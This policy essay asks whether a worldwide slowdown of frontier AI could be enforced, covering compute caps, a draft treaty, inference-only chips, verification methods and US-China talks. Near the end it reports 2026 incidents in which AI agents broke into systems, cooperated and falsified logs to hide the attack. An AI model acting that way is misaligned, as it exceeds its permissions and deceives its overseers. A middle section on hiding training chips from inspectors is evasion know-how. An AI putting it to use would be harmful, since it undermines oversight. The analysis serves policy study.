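Congress could force American companies to slow down, but no authority has that power over the whole world. Countries that agreed on a worldwide limit would have to check on one another, so they would need to limit something that foreign inspectors can find and count. Most proposals would limit compute, because a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of expensive chips and enough electricity for a small city. New training methods would be harder to track, because a researcher can email one across a border.

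### Why compute is the usual point of control

The few suppliers behind AI chips are fairly easy to watch. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, ships them in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a 2026 Mint article by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, points out that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. A country that wanted to build its own lithography machines would first have to develop cutting-edge lasers and optics, and inspectors could watch those industries too.

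Memory and packaging may be even better places to apply a limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, reports that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A limit on memory and packaging would affect little besides AI, while a limit on all advanced processors would also affect phones and laptops. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website (the companion to a 2025 book on superintelligence), similarly claims that governments could monitor the relevant facilities with minimal impact on consumer hardware.

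Large data centers are also hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and network, draw about 150 megawatts. That is roughly as much power as 120,000 American homes use, and all of it turns into heat.

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay calling for a halt to chip production, takes the opposite view, that a data center is easy to hide and a chip factory is not. Both views can be right because data centers vary in size, and one with 100 chips fits in an ordinary office building. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments cannot enforce the rules. Whether a worldwide limit works would then depend on whether training a dangerous model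 requires a run above that size, and on how long that remains true.

### The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The coalition behind it would be led by the United States and China, with a technical body to do the monitoring. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

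The draft treaty limits the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used in a training run. It leaves runs below 10^22 operations unrestricted, allows monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and bans anything larger. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or twenty times the limit. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training altogether rather than hold it at its present level.

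MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody knows that until after training, whereas a developer can calculate the number of operations beforehand. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, similarly describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. It also notes a disagreement over whether to count only pretraining compute or to include the compute used to improve and run a model afterwards.

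The MIRI draft deals with part of this by setting a separate limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, the further training of a finished model. It applies to models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and no government can get those weights back. Governments can still stop people from making large changes to the models, because that takes a lot of chips.

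The monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 provides early warning. If models in this band start doing things that once took far more compute, the technical body learns that methods have improved despite the treaty. Another article restricts research on better algorithms, which is much harder to police because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

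Owners would have to declare any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations. A group small enough to go undeclared therefore couldn't break that limit in a reasonable time.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for such an inventory, since it lists by name the ships that its members had to scrap. Fithian told Nautilus that company accounts already contain most of such a list for chips. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction.

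An inspector can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message that only that chip can sign, then timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, even if its owner has disguised the connection. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy, so inspectors need timing servers near every declared site.

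**Inspections and breaches.** Under the MIRI draft, members could demand a "challenge inspection" of a site they suspect, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. If a country went ahead with dangerous development, the others could respond with trade restrictions, then sabotage, and finally military action against its AI hardware. Often the country would first face the milder penalty of losing access to foreign chips, spare parts and lithography engineers, which would make it hard to expand or even maintain its stock of chips.

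### How to tell training from ordinary use

Counting chips isn't enough to enforce a limit if countries may keep using them, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Companies would be very unwilling to stop serving customers.

Training a model and using it to answer customers produce different traffic between chips. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. In ordinary training, separate groups of chips must combine their updates to the whole model after every step, which means exchanging about two terabytes every few seconds. If the link between the groups carried only one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take more than half an hour. The same link could carry well over 100,000 thousand-word answers every second, so customers would hardly notice the restriction.

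*Article VII*, a related draft treaty on the same If Anyone Builds It website, would let an international agency restrict bandwidth and delay between chips for this reason. Inspectors could also store a tamper-proof record of what a data center computes and rerun random samples on their own machines to check whether the declared model produces the recorded outputs.

Neither check is complete. Some training methods exchange updates only once every few hundred steps and compress them first, so training might still be practical if each exchange took half an hour. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because it consists largely of a model producing answers, which looks like ordinary use until somebody changes the weights. Inspectors would have to watch for new weights as well as heavy traffic.

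*Article VII* addresses these doubts by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use the agency cannot verify. Inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off. This makes the treaty enforceable with quite crude tools. It also makes poor verification extremely expensive for companies, which gives them a strong reason to help develop better methods.

### Chips that can run a model but not train one

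The October 2026 plan by Fithian, Holliday and more than twenty other researchers tries to avoid the problem by changing the chips. If factories made inference-only chips during a ten-year "hardwired" pause, the world could use existing models more every year without adding to its capacity to train new ones.

Training involves running a model forwards to get an answer, working backwards to find out how each weight should change, and then changing the weights. Using a model, called inference, takes only the first step. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs, and that its makers could set it up to run only approved models that had met safety standards.

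How hard this restriction is to get around depends on the type of chip. Running a model and training it both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so engineers might try to find another way to restore functions removed from a flexible chip. A chip with the model's weights permanently built into its circuits is much safer, because nobody can change the weights. The article in Mint gives such chips as one example of what factories could make.

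The start-up Taalas has already built a chip with an AI model etched into the silicon. The chip, called the HC1 and described in the article *Hardwired*, holds Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, on about 200 watts. Nobody had published an independent test of these figures when the article came out.

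The HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If other inference-only chips can do without them too, governments could stop the production of training chips by cutting off almost all supply of both, without affecting the permitted inference-only chips. Inspectors could check that a packaging plant was closed far more easily than they could check what each chip leaving it could do.

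The HC1 may not be a good model for the plan. A model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips at the same density, all working together. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so users can still train it a little. Buyers have so far had little reason to want a chip that becomes obsolete with its model, though a pause on new models would remove that problem.

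Existing chips are the hardest part of the transition. Under the plan, governments would find and register the vast majority of them, check that nobody was using them for frontier training, and gradually replace them with inference-only chips. Researchers could keep some in "scientific preserves" under international control, for work that they declare and do openly.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that cheating would be difficult because of the scale required. To get well beyond GPT-6 Astra, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving paying customers. There would presumably be no customers or payments to support that claim. They also concede that the plan fails without a sufficiently complete census of chips, and that the companies whose models are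 already on sale could become protected monopolists.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) helps explain why the hardwired pause has an advantage over a pause that only forbids training. It examines Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and training happens only in audited clusters. The agreement holds only while each country would still have time to respond if the other secretly advanced.

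The time a secret project would need to reach the frontier shrinks during the pause, even if everybody complies, because both countries keep adding chips. Suppose a secret project could divert 5% of a country's chips and would need 20 months with them to reach the level where both sides stopped. If the country doubles its stock of chips, the project would need only 10 months with the same 5% share. A rival that takes a year to notice the project and respond would have been in time at the start of the pause, but would now be too late.

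*AI breakout time* takes its title from nuclear diplomacy, where breakout time means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to break its promises. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep that time at about a year. A pause that replaces training chips with inference-only ones would lengthen AI breakout time as the old chips disappeared, unless training became much more efficient in the meantime.

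### A fixed limit gets weaker every year

Training will almost certainly become more efficient, and no chip census can prevent this. If a dangerous model takes C₀ operations today, and methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C₀ / gᵗ

Suppose training the dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. After five years, training it would take 10^26/243, or about 4 × 10^23 operations. That is below the main limit in the MIRI draft, so anyone could train it legally, though under monitoring. The table gives the number of H100s needed to finish the run in 100 days, which is about 29,000 today.

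| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations after 5 years | H100s | Operations after 10 years | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 9 × 10^23 | 260 |
| 3× | 4 × 10^23 | 120 | 1.7 × 10^21 | Fewer than 1 |
| 6× | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | 1.7 × 10^18 | Fewer than 1 |

By the end of the last row, one chip could train a dangerous model in little more than an hour. This is hard to believe, which suggests that nobody should extrapolate these rates for ten years. But even at the slowest rate, the number of chips needed falls by more than 90% in five years.

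Some published figures overstate the rate of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. These figures also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and companies spending more on training so that their models cost less to run. Once researchers remove the effect of hardware, algorithmic progress in running models comes out close to the rate in pretraining, so using 900 in the formula would be a mistake.

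Progress would also be slower during a real pause. The rates in the table come from years in which companies ran ever larger experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the gains appear only at large scale. A ban on algorithmic research should slow things further. If a share *a* of normal progress continues, the dangerous model falls below a limit of C* operations after

t = ln(C₀/C*) / (a × ln g) years

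With C₀ at 10^26, the limit at 10^24 and g at 3, normal progress (a = 1) makes the limit useless after 4.2 years. If progress continues at half the normal rate, the limit lasts 8.4 years. For the limit to last ten years, a pause would have to stop about 58% of progress in methods. If methods normally improve tenfold a year, which was Epoch AI's best guess, the pause would have to stop 80%.

This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips, and why the article in Mint says that a pause could last a decade or more "depending on" how quickly training becomes more efficient. The hardwired plan is more exposed to this problem in one respect. AI systems couldn't train their successors on inference-only chips, as Holliday points out, but they could run on those chips in enormous numbers and look for better training methods, which somebody could then try on the remaining training chips.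 Regulators could reduce this danger by not approving models that are good at AI research, but that would mean forbidding some of the most useful models.

Governments could also keep lowering the limit. MIRI's monitored band would help them decide when, and a reduction from 10^24 to 10^23 would hardly affect most people. But eventually the limit would reach the breakdown point, where inspectors would have to search for groups of chips owned by thousands of universities and ordinary companies. A developer with a weaker model may also make up some of the difference by running it for longer on each problem, which a training limit doesn't restrict.

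Negotiating a treaty and bringing it into force also uses up some of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. If progress is threefold each year, a training limit that was right at signing would be 27 times too high after a three-year delay.

### Why some would stop the factories first

Some safety researchers would first stop the production of advanced chips, then research on algorithms, and only then the training of larger models by companies. One version of the plan would keep all three stopped for about 20 years while researchers worked on safety. Other people who want a long pause often start with the largest training runs, as the open letter of 2023 did.

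The order makes sense if the aim is a lasting pause, because it limits the overhang and gives governments more time to catch anyone who cheats. If chip production stops first, companies can keep scaling for a while by using their existing chips more intensively, but only up to a limit. Stopping research on algorithms then keeps those chips from becoming steadily more dangerous. By the time governments ban larger training runs, few companies could carry one out anyway.

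*We need a hardware moratorium now* also puts chips first because they are easier to check. It argues that data and algorithms spread freely, and that governments would struggle to control who uses existing compute for what. An inspector needs much less judgement to confirm that a factory is closed than to determine what a working data center is being used for.

The drawback is that the chips already in use were enough to train GPT-6 Astra. If Christiano is right that very dangerous systems could be 6 to 18 months away, governments that started with the factories might never get to the last step. In that case governments would have to stop large training runs immediately and close the factories at the same time, even though their inspectors weren't ready. If they have five or ten years, starting with the factories is clearly better.

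### Where a cheat would look for chips

A secret project could most easily get its chips from those the census missed. If a country owns a million H100s and inspectors account for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same chips could train an equally capable model in little more than a day. A census therefore has to be much more accurate for a long pause than for a short one. However, chips break down, and a secret project can't openly replace them.

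According to Fithian, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. By his figures, the United States would have far more chips to cheat with than China, though Americans usually worry about Chinese cheating. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to demand strict inspections of American data centers, including the government's.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers an extreme way to hide a frontier training cluster, which is to build it on the seabed. Such a cluster might need 200 megawatts, and undersea cables routinely carry several times that, so power isn't the obstacle. Cooling would be easier than on land.

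Repairs would be the main problem for a secret underwater cluster. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. The operator would need divers or robots working constantly, or many spare chips and connections. An underground site on land would be easier to repair, but satellites might see the heat it released.

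A developer could also spread a run across groups of chips too small to declare. With 16 H100s at each site, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need about 1,800 connected sites, which seems nearly impossible to keep secret. If the compute needed for the same result fell threefold each year, eight sites would be enough after five years. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because spreading a run out wastes some time on communication. Small sites therefore become a serious threat only once training needs much less compute. A compute limit encourages that change, because researchers who can't get more chips will look for methods that need fewer or that work across slow connections.

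**Models that already exist.** *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that if somebody has already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control inference, and measures aimed at training would matter less. Governments would also have to protect the model's weights, since a thief could run a stolen model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Inference-only chips could help if they ran only approved models.

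### What inspectors could use now

Governments could begin with the tools they are developing for export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be in place within about a year. Different checks would confirm that a chip is still where its buyer said it would be, that the buyer is a legitimate organisation, and that nobody is using the chip for a forbidden purpose. The US export control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald add that the same methods could help to monitor an international agreement.

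It is much harder to check how AI chips are used than to check who buys them or where they are. Checking a buyer's identity is ordinary investigative work, and a timed message can show roughly where a chip is if the chip can sign the message securely. Checking use is harder because the owner of a data center has trade secrets, customers' data and possibly military work to protect, so an inspector has to confirm that no forbidden training is going on without learning much else.

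A country can do some checking on its own, for example with satellites, spies and records of chip sales. Other methods, such as inspections or devices attached to the other side's network, need that side's cooperation. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) covers both kinds and ends with a scenario that combines them. Unilateral methods would probably reveal a new frontier data center, but they can't show whether a known one is training a model or serving customers.

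The most ambitious ideas build the checks into the chips, so that a chip reports what it does or will not run as part of a large training run without a licence. Many policy proposals rely on such features. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that engineers have hardly examined them, and assesses the feasibility of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement. Even a good design would take years to matter, because only new chips would have it and old ones would stay in use. It would also have to withstand attacks by a government that owned the chips and could take as long as it wanted to dismantle them.

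Fithian told Nautilus that verification tools are still being developed and will probably take some time to become reliable. He thinks the scale of frontier training makes up for this, since inspectors who only need to notice 100,000 chips can use fairly rough instruments. That is true today, but it becomes less so each year as training gets cheaper. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification, which they could start before a treaty was agreed.

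Until those tools exist, governments can fall back on counting chips, guarding the buildings that house them, and cutting the power to any cluster whose owner can't show what it is doing. Inspectors could do all of this with present technology. These measures would burden everyone who uses the chips for something harmless, especially in the United States, which has the most chips.

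## Whether governments would agree to a worldwide slowdown

Governments would have to send inspectors to count chips, and in late 2026 the US government did not want to. In September President Trump agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next day he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Governments have changed their minds about dangerous technologies before, though it has usually taken years.

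### Most restraint has been national

Katja Grace argues that people can hold back a useful technology because they have done so before. Her examples include cloning, nuclear power, vaccine research, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and gene drives (altered genes that spread through a wild population). She guesses that all of these have substantial economic value and that worries about safety or ethics have slowed them drastically. Such caution can lead to many deaths. Strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide while US regulators kept vaccines against them out of human trials.

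The list shows that restraint is common, but several of its cases are partial slowdowns. France banned fracking while American companies used it to make the United States the world's largest oil producer. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, when China was building more reactors than any other country. In both cases other countries kept using the technology, as critics of a Western AI pause would expect.

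Human cloning and strep A vaccines are better precedents for a worldwide slowdown, because no other country went ahead after the cautious ones refused to. But there was little money in either, and vaccine makers had reasons besides caution to neglect strep A, which mostly kills people in poor countries.

### The moratorium that Asilomar ended

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). One kind could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that might infect people.

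The conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 mostly ended this moratorium, although people often call it the Asilomar moratorium. About 140 participants agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for the researchers it funded. It began to relax the rules a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

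The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. Nobody inspected any laboratories, yet Paul Berg, who had led the call for the moratorium, later wrote that scientists had observed it everywhere. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the results to get any credit for them. Nobody gave up much money either, because the biotechnology industry barely existed.

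An AI company can profit from a secret training run without publishing anything. Its researchers also have less power to stop the work than Berg's colleagues had, because a biologist could delay an experiment by not doing it. If an AI researcher refuses to train the next model, somebody else can train it on the same chips. About a hundred times as many people signed the AI employees' petition of July 2026 as signed Berg's letter, but they asked the US government to act.

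The moratorium is still a useful precedent for how to end a pause. The scientists used the time to design precautions, and resumed most of the work once they had agreed on them. An AI pause would be easier to end safely if governments decided beforehand what developers had to accomplish during it.

### What the nuclear powers gave up

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would destroy its bombs only after other countries had accepted inspections and given up any plans to build their own. The Soviet Union refused because the plan would have left the United States with the only bombs during the transition, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

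Later agreements asked for less:

| Agreement | Who had to agree | What they gave up | What others could check | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Fallout and flashes, without inspectors | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The nuclear powers and countries without the bomb | Most members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons | Declared nuclear sites, through inspections | Still in force, though North Korea left in 2003 |
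| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Additional long-range missile launchers | Silos and submarines, by satellite | Five years, then informally |
| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Deployed long-range warheads above 1,550 | Bases, through up to 18 inspections a year | 2011 to February 2026, with no inspections after March 2020 |

Grace counts nuclear non-proliferation among the world's impressive feats of coordination, and she is right that it has held up better than many people expected. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, though dozens could have built them. But the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs. A worldwide limit on frontier AI would require the two leading countries to stop advancing, which is closer to what the Soviet Union rejected in 1946.

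The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. In AI, China is behind the United States but close enough to think it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says this complicates talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Neither government has an obvious reason to agree to stay where it is.

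Governments also tended to limit what they could easily see. The test ban left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell a bomb from an earthquake, and both went on testing underground for decades. SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides put more warheads on their missiles. A limit on training compute has the same weakness, because developers can find ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

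Cheating on an AI agreement could matter more than cheating on a nuclear one. Twenty hidden warheads would have given a country almost no advantage over an opponent with 1,550, but it might gain a lot from hiding one successful training run if the resulting model greatly accelerated its research. An AI treaty might therefore need better inspections than the nuclear treaties had, although the inspectors would have less experience.

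Nuclear weapons also earn no money. Governments paid for them, so limiting them could save money, whereas limiting AI would cost companies and their investors a great deal.

Nuclear arms control is in poor shape. New START ended in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In November the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable for binding talks on cutting their arsenals, according to El Balad's *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (2026). These governments can't yet schedule negotiations on nuclear weapons, which they have understood for 80 years, so they are unlikely to agree quickly to slow AI while they are still racing to develop it.

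### Washington and Beijing talk about incidents

Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

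Some members of Congress want a slowdown, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who called on Congress to pause advanced AI development "with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), so bills to do this may get further in 2027. But Trump could veto them, and Congress cannot negotiate a treaty with China by itself. A worldwide slowdown before January 2029 would almost certainly need Trump's support.

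China's leaders sound more worried about control but have not offered to slow down. Xi Jinping told Trump on 19 November that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same newspaper had dismissed Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to cut off its supply of advanced chips.

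The Chinese foreign ministry made a similar complaint on 16 November, after the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and supply chains. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed "small circles", according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). That day the US Commerce Department also restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries.

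China's interest in signing an agreement would depend partly on its terms. If nobody could build models more capable than today's best American ones, Chinese companies could still catch up, and the American lead would disappear. If everyone had to slow down by the same proportion, China would remain behind. China therefore has more reason to accept a fixed limit on capability, while the United States has more reason to accept a proportional slowdown. Neither government has proposed either kind of agreement.

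Britain has called for a global pact, and in 2023 it hosted the first international AI safety summit, which the United States and China attended. It can bring governments together and lend them technical expertise, but it has few frontier developers of its own to slow down. It also joined one of the groups that China objects to by signing the November declaration, which may make it a less convincing mediator.

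The agreements between the United States and China so far concern communication. At their September summit, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

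There is no confirmation that the exchange took place as planned. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had first discussed AI in September, as part of the two countries' trade talks. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the two governments could say they had kept their promise even if the later session didn't happen.

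The incident channel also needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. One likely reason for a notification is an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack.

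After Shenzhen, Bessent also announced an understanding that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but it would not slow AI development even if both sides followed it fully.

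These talks could still make a later limit easier. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments that use similar tests would agree more easily on which models are too dangerous. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

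### Popular in polls, expensive in practice

Americans are much more open to slowing AI than their president is. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 US adults, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities develop more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults. Of these, 64% thought developers should either not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never create it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

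The attack on Hugging Face happened after both surveys and may have increased support. But neither survey's question covered what people might lose from a slowdown or what to do if China refused to join. Someone can sincerely support safety rules in a survey and still vote against a politician whose rules lower the value of their pension. The results show that a slowdown would not start out unpopular, but they are little help in predicting how long the support would last.

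A slowdown could be expensive. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software produced 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. This overstates AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary computing and the United States imports much of the equipment. Even so, suddenly halting data center construction could push a slowly growing economy into recession. Companies would also still owe money on their long-term computing contracts.

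Governments could reduce the economic damage of a slowdown by letting companies keep selling their existing models. Most businesses are still learning to use these models, so the benefits would keep growing for a while even without better ones. Investors would lose more than users, because they invested expecting profits from models that nobody has trained yet.

The harm from delaying AI's benefits is harder to estimate. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. If he is even partly right, many people would die during a ten-year pause of diseases that doctors could otherwise have cured. Grace acknowledges that a small delay matters little to later generations but could mean that people alive today narrowly miss the benefits. How much this should count against a delay depends on how likely AI is to kill those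 same people before they could benefit.

### Is a pause worth attempting?

Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, would sacrifice large benefits and might put authoritarian states ahead, but he still wants governments to try to coordinate. His September plan includes working with authoritarian countries, and he wrote that "we owe it to humanity to try", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The events of the autumn support his view that a pause is infeasible, but they are nearly as strong evidence against his own international proposals, which Trump also rejected.

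The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers the danger much greater. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. If that is true, no benefit can justify continuing, and an authoritarian government would gain nothing by winning the race. The campaign group PauseAI also wants an international treaty, but its supporters don't need to be so certain of disaster, because a moderate chance of extinction would justify trying for a treaty that will probably fail.

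Suppose a worldwide pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 10%, and a campaign has a 5% chance of achieving it. The campaign then lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which is a very large benefit for the money spent on lobbying. But suppose milder rules like Amodei's would lower the risk by 10 points, and the campaign also cuts their chance of passing from 30% to 15%. That raises the risk by 1.5 points, which cancels the gain.

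All of these figures are invented, but they show where the two sides could disagree even if they shared an estimate of the danger. Campaigners can reply that demanding a pause makes milder rules look moderate and so helps them pass. There is little evidence either way. The milder rules were making little progress in Washington before the pause campaign grew, so it is hard to blame the campaign for their failure.

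Dave Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, and other critics think AI companies' calls for a slowdown serve the companies' own interests. This is plausible, because a chief executive who warns that AI is becoming too powerful also advertises how powerful the company's products are. Companies also give up nothing by asking governments to slow everyone down while the president is refusing to do it.

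Mark Zuckerberg's opposition is consistent with this explanation, since Meta has been trying to catch up with the leading companies and a slowdown might keep it behind, but it is equally consistent with sincere disagreement. ABC News describes some technology leaders as bristling at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

The best test of a company's sincerity is whether it accepts losses it could have avoided. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, though outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". That sounds stronger than Altman's version, in which AI progress is slower than it could be but still rapid. OpenAI would show that it meant Lehane's version by naming a limit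 it would accept and lobbying for it against the president's wishes.

Karpf's suspicion matters even if the companies are right about the danger, because the companies supply much of the evidence governments have. An official who thinks the warnings are marketing will discount the incidents the companies report. Such an official will find evidence from victims and outside investigators more persuasive. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a health data portal.

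### Did the incidents of 2026 change governments' minds?

Christiano wrote in 2023 that he did not expect a global pause without much clearer evidence of serious risk. The incidents of 2026 are the first real test of how governments respond to such evidence. Nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. That attack and the year's other break-ins were public, and outside groups investigated some of them.

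Governments responded to the attack on Hugging Face. Within about ten weeks, the United States and China had agreed to create their incident channel, and Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord a few days later. In November, the United States tightened chip restrictions, and the two presidents reached their unwritten understanding on military AI. None of these measures limits the training of a more capable model in the United States. The chip restrictions might slow China, but they are meant to keep the United States ahead.

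This is consistent with Christiano's view, since he treated clearer evidence as necessary for a global pause and never claimed it would be sufficient. His condition also may not have been met. The incidents showed that AI agents will break rules, cooperate and conceal what they are doing, but the incidents did little damage and people regained control. An official could reasonably conclude that AI companies need better security, without believing that AI might permanently escape human control.

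Trump's remarks suggest that he has not accepted that the larger risk is real. The prospects for a treaty would be much worse if he had accepted this and still refused to slow down. A more serious incident might still change his mind, but relying on one would be dangerous, because an incident serious enough to convince every government might also be too serious to recover from.

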